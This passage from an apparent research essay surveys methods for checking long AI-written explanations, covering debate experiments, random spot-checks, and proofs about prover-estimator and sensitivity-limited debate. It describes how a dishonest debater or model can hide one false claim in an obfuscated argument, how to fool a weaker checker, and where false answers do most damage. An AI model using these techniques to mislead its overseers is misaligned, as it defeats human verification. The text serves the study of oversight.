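The judges in the story experiments, like the official in the flu debate, hadn't read the text. But a 5,000-word story is 1/200 the length of the one-million-word explanation, and a debater who has read all of it can easily remember most of it. Everyone also trusted the story, so a quotation saying that the ship returned to the Moon was enough to prove that it did. These experiments therefore test whether debate helps a judge use a text, but provide almost no evidence on whether it helps a judge check one, because a quotation from a text that needs checking may itself be false.

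### Experiments in which the judge could see the problem

Jiang and colleagues criticise the hidden-text experiments for a related reason. Keeping a text from the judge creates an artificial handicap, and they argue that missing information is a poor stand-in for missing ability. One good quotation can tell a judge what happened in a story they haven't read, but a quotation about physics may teach nothing to a judge who can't follow the physics. This criticism matters a great deal for checking the explanatory text, because someone who reads the right part still has to recognise what is wrong with it. It matters less for using the text, where missing information is a large part of the problem.

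Elasky and colleagues tested debate when the judge could see everything. One model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, which had no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and wrong solutions. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge had done its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

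| Debating model and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy | Judge checked for itself: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
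| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, and the researchers consider this figure more reliable. The gains for the last two pairs could be due to chance.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, usually because the critic gave them something concrete, such as an input that made a program fail. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement instead of testing it. With only five pairs, this explanation is well supported but not established. The pairs that improved were also the most capable, so the effect of these conditions may be hard to separate from that of general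 ability.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairs that improved, removing the later speeches left 94 to 99 per cent of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant didn't produce the same gain, so the benefit there didn't come simply from more computation. For tasks like these, a developer could save money by asking for only one answer and one critique.

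The result doesn't show that later turns are useless for a million-word text. Elasky and colleagues' judges could see the whole solution, so the debaters didn't need to guide them to the relevant part. In the dispute over the tree, later turns take the judge from a claim about a million words to a single part. The experiment gives some reason to expect that, once the judge reaches that part, one clear objection will provide most of the help the judge needs.

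It is less clear that the judge could act on the objection. A judge can run a program on the critic's example and see it fail, but a judge who knows nothing about dogs has no comparable way to test the objection that malamutes are not heavier than huskies, and may just repeat what each side claims. The critic would need to point to something the judge can check, such as another passage or a photograph in D. Elasky and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism might work for tasks that are harder to check, but they didn't test this.

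Jiang and colleagues concluded that weak judges need a different procedure altogether. In their version, called Disagreement Resolution, two models look for the point on which their disagreement turns, and each may adopt the other's answer. The judge sees the discussion and makes the final choice. The tests used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other expert subjects on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. Average accuracy with two weak judges was as follows:

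| Procedure | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 |
| Debate | 49.2 |
| Two separate consultants | 57.0 |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1 |

Debate did about as well as choosing at random between the two models' answers, and worse than letting them make their cases separately. This poor result probably depends on the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which are small and dated. When the researchers tried stronger judges with one pair of debating models, debate came out about three points ahead.

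The collaborative procedure also leaves the judge with little to do. The models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and when they agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Always accepting the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have given an average accuracy of 64.6 per cent, slightly better than the procedure achieved. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally honest, and they warn that the models can agree on a wrong answer. That risk is serious when one of the models may have written the text. If both are copies of the model that wrote it and share its mistake about huskies, they will agree with each other and the judge will see no dispute.

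## Checking parts chosen at random

A judge who picks parts at random could still come across a mistake that both models share, because the selection doesn't depend on what any model detects or reports.

### How many parts to check

Suppose that a share p of the parts is wrong. A judge checks k parts at random and always recognises a wrong one. Each check misses with probability 1 − p, so the chance of finding at least one wrong part is

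1 − (1 − p)^k

If 100 of the 2,000 parts are wrong, p is 5 per cent. The chance that 59 checks all miss is 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one wrong part is just over 95 per cent. At two minutes a part, this takes about two hours. The chance doesn't depend on the length of the text, so 59 checks would be enough even for a trillion words in two billion parts, if 5 per cent of the parts were wrong.

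If only one part is wrong, 59 checks find it about 3 per cent of the time, and a judge who never draws the same part twice needs 1,900 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The table also assumes no repeats, but the formula allows them. This makes little difference when 100 parts are wrong (59 checks instead of 58), but for a single wrong part it raises the number of checks from 1,900 to about 5,990.

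| Wrong parts out of 2,000 | Chance that 59 checks find one | Checks needed for 95% | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 58 | 2 hours |
| 20 | 45% | 277 | 9 hours |
| 2 | 6% | 1,553 | 52 hours |
| 1 | 3% | 1,900 | 63 hours |

Reading the whole text takes 67 hours, so for one or two wrong parts the judge might as well read all of it.

Random checks therefore suit a text that can tolerate some errors, such as a library of separate rules of thumb. If the rule is only that most parts must hold, five checks are enough to catch a text that breaks it, since five clean draws from a text that is at least half wrong happen at most once in 32 tries. Random checks are of little use for a long proof, or for anything else in which every part must hold. Many texts will be mixed. If the guidebook had 100 definitions and 1,900 examples, a judge could read all the definitions in under three and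 a half hours and sample the examples. (A developer could also draw a part more often the more the verdict depends on it, but someone would have to work out which parts those are.)

The formula holds wherever the errors are, even if they are clustered or a hostile model placed them, as long as the model can't predict which parts will be drawn. The developer therefore has to finalize the text before drawing the parts to check.

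The search for Z creates a further problem because it compares many candidates. If a thousand candidates each have 5 per cent of their parts wrong, about 50 of them will pass all 59 checks by luck. A developer who used the checks to filter candidates during the search could easily end up with one of those 50. It would be safer to draw a fresh sample only once, from the winning text.

Checks on single parts, however many are made, will not reveal the guidebook's confusion of kilograms and pounds, because it lies in a conflict between two parts. If a judge drew random pairs of parts instead, the chance that 59 draws would include the conflicting pair is about 1 in 34,000.

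### The 722 mathematical manuscripts

OpenAI created a large practical case on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the proofs without a Lean version could contain errors.

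Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that 719 manuscripts remained and that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean version.

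Suppose mathematicians checked 30 of the 722 manuscripts, chosen at random, and found no faults. If 10 per cent of the manuscripts were faulty, 30 clean checks would happen only about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30), so the mathematicians could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 10 per cent were faulty. That would help someone decide whether the collection deserves attention, but it would still allow for around 70 faulty manuscripts, and it wouldn't show that any theorem outside the sample was correct. In the first day's corrections, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, and a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 88 per cent of the time.

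The sample's results would also apply only to the manuscripts OpenAI released. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes these as the results the company judged significant enough to publish. A low rate of faults among them therefore wouldn't show how often the model was right on the 4,000 problems.

Mathematicians could make better use of their time by drawing only from results without a Lean version. If a result has a Lean version, the computer has already checked every step, and a person mainly needs to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and that its assumptions are reasonable. A developer can formalise a whole release if it is small enough. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes an earlier release for which the company's staff helped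 to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. There is no equivalent of Lean for subjects like dog breeds or flu seasons, so most of an explanatory text would still need human judgement.

That judgement may take far longer than two minutes. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A check like this has no clear outcome. If the mathematicians left such manuscripts out of the count, their result would cover only the readable ones, and a manuscript that nobody can follow seems more likely than most to contain a mistake.

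### Random checks on a single untrusted model

*How to Avoid Debate*, a July 2026 paper by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, turns random checking into a formal proof system with one model. They avoid debate because it assumes that the two models are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. Their method instead assumes that some judgements can be wrong without changing the final answer.

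They call a computation ε-robust if its answer stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the human judgements in it are wrong, whichever judgements those are. If ε is 5 per cent and the computation uses 2,000 judgements, any 100 of them can be wrong without changing the answer. The simplest version of the method works like this:

1. The model carries out the whole computation and lists every question that calls for human judgement, with the answer it expects a person to give.
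2. It sends the checker a hash of the list. This is a short code that commits the model to the list, because finding a different list with the same code would take an infeasible amount of computation.
3. It gives a cryptographic proof that it knows a list with this hash, and that its final answer follows if the judgements on the list are right. The checker doesn't have to read the list.
4. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, and the model reveals them.
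5. A person answers those questions. The checker accepts the model's final answer only if the person agrees with every entry.

If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the probability that 2/ε random checks all miss the errors is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is never more than 1/e², or about 14 per cent. If fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the final answer is still right. With ε at 5 per cent, a person answers 40 questions. Answering 60 lowers the chance of a miss to about 5 per cent. The cryptography also guarantees that the model settled its answers before it knew which ones the person would see.

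This version is secure only against a model with realistic limits on its computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi also prove a version that holds against unlimited computing power, but when some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones, the number of judgements it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels of dependence. In another version, a single query is enough even without robustness, provided that a low-degree polynomial can represent the source of the answers. They suggest a database as an example. This last version seems hard to apply to a person, because the checker has to query the polynomial at a random point, which usually won't correspond to a question anyone could ask.

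Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-model method works for every computation when it treats the source of judgements as a black box. Intuitively, a computation's result can depend on the unpredictable answers to many questions, so the checker would have to check every answer, just as a judge looking for one wrong part has to read almost all 2,000. Classical results in this area avoid the problem by using the internal structure of a computation, but nobody can write out human judgement as a formula.

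A second model overcomes this limit by pointing to the wrong answer, as Bob does in the circuit game. Provided that the second model finds the error, debate therefore helps most with texts that a single error can invalidate, where random checks are weakest.

It isn't clear how many real tasks are robust. The paper argues that they should be, since people make mistakes and an answer that one mistake can reverse means little. It suggests adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority view. For a text in which every part must hold, however, this doesn't raise ε. If five people judge each of 2,000 parts, changing three of the 10,000 judgements, all on the same part, can reverse the verdict. That is 0.03 per cent of the judgements, compared with 0.05 per cent when one person judges each part. Majorities protect against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest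 model would put its false answers where they mattered most. The paper lists when redundancy helps as an open question and leaves practical tests of the method to future work.

The checker also has to know the procedure that the model claims to have followed. The tree of 2,000 assistants that answers a question about flu is such a procedure, though it isn't robust if losing one report about counting rules changes the forecast. The explanatory text itself has no procedure to check, because a search found it and nobody knows in advance how to derive it. The paper leaves that case for later work.

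### When a judge sees only one step

All this arithmetic assumes that judges recognise a wrong part when they read it. Ought, a research organisation that studied how to break hard thinking into small pieces, tested a similar skill in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Each judge saw only one step of an argument.

The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they thought was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was that the film took a progressive view of gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, true or false, with smaller claims and backed each with quotations. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review estimated how likely a smaller claim was given its quotations, or how likely the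 main claim was if the smaller ones were true. The main claim passed only if every step did.

Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 of which had true main claims, and collected 2,722 judgements, including those on simpler versions of the same arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so any success with the full arguments came from the evidence.

The judges gave widely different estimates for the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and the average estimate for most steps was above 50 per cent even when the expert considered the claim false. At least four people judged each step, so Ought needed a rule for combining their estimates, and the verdicts depended heavily on that rule. The table shows three of the rules Ought tried.

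| Estimate used for each step | Needed to pass | Share of passed claims that were true | Share of true claims that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest | 29% | 90% | 38% |
| A quarter of the way up | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Middle | 75% | 60% | 25% |

The best rule passed a claim if nearly the lowest estimate reached 23 per cent. It passed 11 claims, ten of them true, but rejected the other 14 true claims. Ought chose this rule after seeing the data, so it would probably do worse on new arguments. A simpler version, with quotations directly supporting the main claim, also passed 11 claims, nine of them true, so the experiment doesn't show that breaking the argument into more steps helped.

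Ought also examined the nine false claims that passed under a rule that used the 25th-percentile estimate. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One of these eight was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the reviewer stressed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the politics in particular. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic view of history. The second expert couldn't point out the gap because the rules allowed only quotations, and no quotation stated what was missing.

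Twelve true claims failed under the same rule. In eight, the expert's mistakes in building the argument contributed substantially. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, two paragraphs of description together made a film sound innovative, although no sentence called it that.

The experiment was small, and Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments. Judges also saw only a few hundred characters at a time, much less than a 500-word part. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume a judge will spot every wrong part. If a judge recognises only half of the wrong parts, the 5 per cent that are wrong count as 2.5 per cent in the formula, and the judge needs 119 checks instead of 59. More checks don't help with a kind of error that nobody can recognise from one part.

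### Critiques and explanations from a model

A model could help the judge check each part that is chosen. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the September 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues with the conference schedule, reviews several studies of such help. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that model-written critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss. In a 2024 study of fact-checking by Si and colleagues, explanations made people faster but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers.

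The difference may arise because a critique directs the judge to something in the text, while an explanation gives the judge a reason to stop looking. That would fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that a concrete objection gave their judges most of the benefit of debate. But a persuasive critique of a sound part could mislead the judge, and these results don't show how often that happens.

The form of the help can also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which "cognitive forcing", a design that pushes people to think for themselves before relying on an AI, reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. In a 2024 study, training a model to convince a weaker checker made its solutions easier for people to check when they had little time. In an exploratory 2025 study, people made better decisions about graduate admissions when they could discuss them with a language model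 through a special interface. These studies suggest asking the judge for a verdict on the part before showing a critique, though none tested this on a long explanatory text.

### Allowing for the checker's own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also built a mathematical model of a review in which the person can make mistakes. It uses two numbers for each check. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes one check with probability at most

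1 − c(1 − q)

Suppose the claim is that fewer than 5 per cent of the guidebook's parts are wrong. If the claim is false, at least 5 per cent of the parts are wrong, so q is 0.95. If the judge does 99 per cent of checks correctly, the formula gives 0.9505. The judge then needs sixty clean checks in a row to bring the chance of accepting the false claim below 5 per cent. A perfect judge would need fifty-nine, so a careful person's occasional mistakes barely weaken the protection against bad texts.

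The judge's mistakes do much more damage to good texts than to bad ones. If any failed check rejects the text, a completely sound text is certain to pass 59 checks only if the judge does all of them correctly. A judge who does each check correctly 99 per cent of the time will get all 59 right about 55 per cent of the time (0.99^59). This is the text's minimum chance of passing, because a judge who misreads a sound part may still pass it. If half of the mistakes are harmless in this way, the text passes about 74 per cent of the time. If the model also has to supply material for each check, and does so adequately only 99 per cent of the time, the minimum falls to about 31 per cent.

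A developer could reduce false alarms by sending each failed part to two more judges and rejecting the text only if both agree that the part is wrong. If the judges' mistakes are independent, a sound part then fails about once in a million checks, while the judges still catch 97 per cent of the wrong parts they check. But the mistakes probably won't be independent. Ought's judges tended to believe claims and often overlooked the same missing evidence, and asking more people with the same weakness would give false confidence.

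If some errors in the text are acceptable, the developer could also allow a few failed checks. With 124 checks and up to two failures allowed, a text with 5 per cent of its parts wrong would still pass only about 5 per cent of the time if the judge recognised every wrong part. A sound text would pass about 87 per cent of the time even if the judge wrongly failed 1 per cent of its parts.

Random checks work poorly for some claims, however careful the person is. In one of the paper's examples, a schedule of ten sessions has 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time, with repeats allowed. If only one requirement fails, each draw has a 1 per cent chance of selecting it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the organiser does 90 per cent of checks correctly, 332 checks would have to pass before the risk of accepting a bad schedule fell below 5 per cent. Checking every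 requirement once would take 100 checks and, if the organiser made no mistakes, would show whether the schedule met them all.

Random checks work much better when each has a high chance of exposing an error. Suppose a model claims that one 20-by-20 grid of numbers is the product of two others. Multiplying the grids directly is exact, but a person could easily make a mistake. A test invented by Freivalds in 1977 multiplies each grid by a random list of zeros and ones, and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person with a fixed amount of time has a 93.8 per cent chance of doing the full multiplication correctly, so the risk of accepting a wrong product is up to 6.2 per cent. Splitting the same time among five random tests lowers this to 3.3 per cent, and a correct product still passes at least 91 per cent of the time. Five is the only number of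 tests that meets the paper's targets of at most 5 per cent for accepting a wrong product and 10 per cent for rejecting a correct one. Four tests accept too many wrong products, and six or more can reject too many correct ones. These figures depend on assumptions about how reliably people calculate, since the paper has no data from people.

The nearest equivalent for the guidebook would be to label a random photograph from D by following the text, then compare the result with the known label. Each test would use several entries at once. It could expose an entry that gives wrong answers, but not the white-pixel rule, so someone would still have to read the parts to judge whether they are plausible.

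The organiser can combine random checks with chosen ones. In another version of the schedule example, one check in five is random and the organiser uses the rest to follow up anything that looks suspicious. This could find a conflict much sooner in practice. But the model's answers might steer the organiser away from the conflict, so only the random checks count towards the guarantee, and the organiser needs 1,663 passed checks instead of 332.

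Developers might prefer to have a model do the checking, and Zhang and colleagues report simulations of this. One model answered a question and defended its answer, while a second model questioned the first and decided whether to accept the answer. These checkers chose their own questions, so the paper's guarantees don't apply to them. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted unchanged 7 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 47 wrong first answers and 101 of its 151 right ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 cases, and in 18 when they also told Sonnet that the checker was a smaller model. On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32 per cent of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25 per cent of its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it checked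 GPT-5.5 on the same questions, accepting 37 per cent of the wrong answers and 73 per cent of the right ones.

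## Guarding against errors that neither model can locate

Debate can expose a single fatal error that random checks would miss, but only if the second model can find it. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this condition often fails. In their experiments, people could defend a wrong answer with an argument so long that neither side could say which step was faulty. Barnes and Christiano had remedies for evasive answers and shifting definitions, but none for these obfuscated arguments.

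### A number that must have factors

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Two debaters disagree about whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself:

1. The honest debater runs a test that recognises such numbers without finding their factors, and proves that the test is reliable.
2. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims: no factor is smaller than X, and no factor is larger than X. If both are true, the number has no factors.
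3. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. Whichever one they go on to discuss, the dishonest debater can split it again in the same way.

A debater who could name the false claim every time could factor the number. The smaller factor is below 2^1024, so always choosing the half of the remaining range that contains it would find it in about 1,024 choices. No known method does this efficiently, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that.

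The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, insisting that one of its steps must be wrong without saying which. A judge who checks any step of that proof will find it correct, but will also almost always find no factors when checking a small range of numbers in the dishonest argument.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this particular trick to defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that a mistake in a short proof would be easy to find, unlike a factor of RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to name a mistake would then count in favour of the proof.

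Barnes and Christiano found no such difference in their physics problems. They described dishonest arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaws except by looking at every step. The honest arguments were long too. One had about 30 steps with less than half of it written out, and the widest gap between the two sides' probabilities for a final statement was 100 per cent against 96. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

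A debater can build such an argument without any special knowledge of what is true. They pick a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely if it is wrong. They assert this claim, assert that it implies their answer, and then defend both assertions in the same way.

In formal logic, a debater can use this method to hide exactly one false statement. Suppose F is false. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then asserts "A" and "A implies F". ("A implies F" is false only when A is true and F is false.) The first assertion is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. To defend A, the debater picks another such statement, B, and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". Both hold if A is true. If A is false, exactly one fails, and which one depends on B. Each round doubles the number of statements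 but leaves only one of them false. After eleven rounds there are 2,048 statements, about as many as the million-word explanation has parts.

The judge then sees a long argument in which every step they examine passes, and an opponent who still rejects the conclusion. The opponent could be honest, or could be attacking a sound argument in bad faith. The judge could tell which by knowing whether the opponent would have found any flaw that existed. But an honest debater may know this only from experience, such as a feeling that one way of approaching a physics problem tends to get messy, and may be unable to convey that to the judge.

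### Why a long explanation is exposed

A million-word text might seem safe because all of it is already written down. Barnes and Christiano note that developers who can check every step don't need a complicated debate. They can have the debaters write out their whole arguments, then have a model trained to imitate a human judge check them. Current models can easily read 2,000 parts, so this check should catch any fault that a person would recognise from reading one part.

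The problem arises in parts that nobody can judge by reading alone. In the flu example, part 90 contains the claim that a bad season in Australia often comes before a bad one in Europe. A judge who doubts this needs to see the evidence, and a model that learned it from billions of examples may need far more than a million words to present it. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a computation can be short in a form an AI can judge but too long for the AI to write out in a form people can judge. The debaters then have to expand only the disputed claim, one level at a time, and a dishonest defender of the text can choose an expansion that hides the flaw.

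Human experts have the same difficulty. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident in far more claims than they could support, in a reasonable time, with a written argument that a layperson could verify step by step.

Amplification has this problem too. In reply to a comment, Barnes said that the equivalent in amplification is splitting a question into smaller ones that the model doesn't know how to answer. A tree of assistants that splits a question this way and gets the wrong answer can look just like one that splits it well, unless someone examines the entire tree.

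Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose a flaw. The argument must either be small enough for people to find a single error, or robust enough that only many errors could overturn it. Barnes and Christiano saw learning the prior as a possible way to supervise the rest of what a model knows, particularly knowledge that comes from patterns in data instead of step-by-step reasoning. The proposal is somewhat circular, because the explanatory text is supposed to help where debate fails, but if the text is too long to read, people need debate or something like it to check it.

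### Giving probabilities instead of naming the error

In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater couldn't name the false claim but could have given a sensible probability for each claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, June 2025, revised July 2026) builds a new kind of debate on this difference. The paper compares it to code review, where a reviewer may be unable to find a bug but can often say where bugs are likely and ask for more tests.

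One model, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to give probabilities. With Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator, the debate goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice divides the claim into smaller ones.
4. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on each other.
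5. The rules work out what these new probabilities imply about the claim Alice divided. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice predicted, she gains points and Bob loses them. If it differs in the other direction, Bob gains and she loses.
6. Alice picks the smaller claim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong, and they repeat the process from step 2.
7. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining claim, and the same kind of scoring compares Bob's last probability with the person's verdict.

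Each round is worth more than the one before. If Bob lies in the early rounds, he must eventually contradict himself or disagree with the person, and an honest Alice then wins back more than she lost.

An honest Alice can rely on this only if her argument is stable. Suppose each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The division is ρ-stable if these errors overturn the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. If all 99 steps of an argument must hold, ρ is 99, because a single error that is equally likely to be in any step always overturns the conclusion, even though each step has only a 1 in 99 chance of being wrong. If a claim needs the support of a majority of papers and has the support of two-thirds, ρ is about 4.

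An example shows what goes wrong without stability. Suppose ρ is 4 and Alice divides the claim once before a person judges. The opening answers are then worth up to 1/16 of a point, the comparison of Bob's probabilities up to 1/4, and the person's verdict up to 1. Suppose also that Alice says the claim is true and Bob gives it a probability of zero.

| Alice's claim | What Bob says about the smaller claims | Alice's average score |
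|---|---|---|
| True: 66 of 99 papers support it and 50 are enough | Whatever costs him least | At least 0.25 |
| True: all 99 steps hold, as they must | One step is wrong, and each is equally likely | 0.01 |
| False: one of 99 necessary steps is wrong, and neither knows which | One step is wrong, and each is equally likely | 0 |

In the first case, Bob can keep denying the claim only by denying that at least 17 of the 66 papers support it. His probabilities for the 66 papers are then wrong by an average of at least 17/66, or about 26 per cent, and Alice can pick a paper where he is at least that far off. If he admits that the papers support the claim, he contradicts his opening answer and loses 0.25. If he had accepted the claim at the start, he would have lost only 1/16, or about 0.06, so he would have done better by answering honestly.

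In the second case, Bob spreads a small doubt over all 99 steps. Whichever step Alice picks, his probability is wrong by only 1/99, so he loses about 0.01 by lying, instead of the 0.06 he would have lost by telling the truth. In the third case, he says the same thing and is right. Alice can't expect to gain anything by challenging him, because she doesn't know where the error is either. The scores for the true and false arguments differ by only 0.01.

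Bob can therefore defeat an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, but he can defeat many sound arguments the same way. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors accept that their method rejects a true claim if Alice can find only an unstable argument for it.

### What the proof guarantees

The proof has two parts. First, if Alice can answer every smaller question correctly and has a stable argument, answering honestly gives her an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ at 4 and three levels, this is 1/256. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with only moderately more computation can limit her average score to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 80 per cent of the time, he can limit her to about 0.8/256. Alice therefore does best by answering honestly, and developers can tell from her average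 score whether training has worked.

This guarantee holds on average over questions, so the debate may still give the wrong result on a particular question. That is a serious weakness for someone who needs a verdict on a single explanation. The search makes it worse, because the explanation it selects may be one of the rare cases in which the method fails.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by starting with uniform guesses and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them from the true answers. Nobody can make those corrections without knowing the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds such a Bob. The bound on his computation grows more than eightfold with each additional smaller claim, so Alice can divide a claim into only a few smaller ones at a time.

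The July 2026 revision also corrected an error in the main theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, while the new one limits the chance of error in each smaller claim taken by itself. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found and fixed the problem, and also developed a different method with Brown-Cohen.

### Putting a limit on sensitivity

In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed rules under which Bob gives no probabilities at all. Their method handles the same kind of stable argument, but its guarantee applies to every individual question:

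1. Alice gives her answer, divides the question into smaller claims and marks each one true or false. Under the agreed aggregation rule, her marks must lead to her answer.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of her argument. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, favouring those that matter most to the answer. Alice then has to defend her mark on that claim by dividing it again.
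4. At the lowest level, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if she marked it correctly.

To calculate sensitivity, Bob gives each smaller claim a weight. Every set of errors that would overturn the answer must have a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all the weights as small as he can. That sum is the sensitivity, known in mathematics as fractional block sensitivity, and is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate. He then picks a claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's answer is wrong, her wrong marks have a total weight of at least 1, so his chance of picking one is at least 1 divided by the sensitivity.

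In the 99-paper example, at least 17 of Alice's 66 statements must be lies if the claim is false. Bob gives each statement a weight of 1/17, for a sensitivity of 66/17, or about 4, and has roughly a 1/4 chance of picking a lie. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, each statement needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. With the limit set at 4, Bob then wins by showing that the argument's sensitivity is over the limit, even if the claim is true.

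Now suppose the argument has three levels. Alice supports each paper with 99 smaller findings and each finding with 99 observations, with a sensitivity of 4 at every level. If her answer is false, each run has a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64, of reaching a lie at the bottom. About 190 runs give a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie. At two minutes a judgement, that would take a person a little over six hours.

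The full tree has 99³, or 970,299, statements at the bottom, which would take one person about 16 years to judge. Alice doesn't have to write most of them, because she writes only the branches that Bob picks. Each run needs 297 statements, 99 at each level, so 190 runs need about 56,000. Plain random checks could achieve much the same if the whole tree already existed.

Bob only has to understand how the answer depends on the statements, not know which of them are false. Li and colleagues consider this a major advantage over the original form of debate. Honesty is also each side's best policy whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

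Raising the limit on sensitivity from 4 to 10 would let Alice use more delicate arguments, but with three levels it would increase the number of runs from about 190 to about 3,000. Dividing an argument more finely doesn't avoid this problem. If all 2,000 parts of the guidebook must hold, Alice could keep splitting the text in two, and each split would have a sensitivity of only 2. But over eleven splits the sensitivity multiplies to 2,048, so Bob's chance of catching a lie is no better than if he had picked one of the parts at random.

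The tree of summaries from earlier does better. Both nodes below the top had to pass, and every other summary needed six of the ten nodes below it to pass. If Alice says that all ten always pass, at least five of the ten must be lies for a summary to fail, which gives a sensitivity of 2. Multiplied over the four levels, the total sensitivity is 16, and 47 runs give a 95 per cent chance of catching a false verdict. If she says that only six of the ten pass, the sensitivity at each of the three lower levels is 6, the total is 432, and Bob needs about 1,300 runs. The same rule can need few runs for a good text and many for one that barely passes.

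### What better rules cannot fix

Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do much better on these arguments. They allow the checker to see the entire tree, choose each question in light of earlier answers and talk to Alice as much as it likes. They also give it an honest Bob to help. If each of d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε still needs at least

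(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

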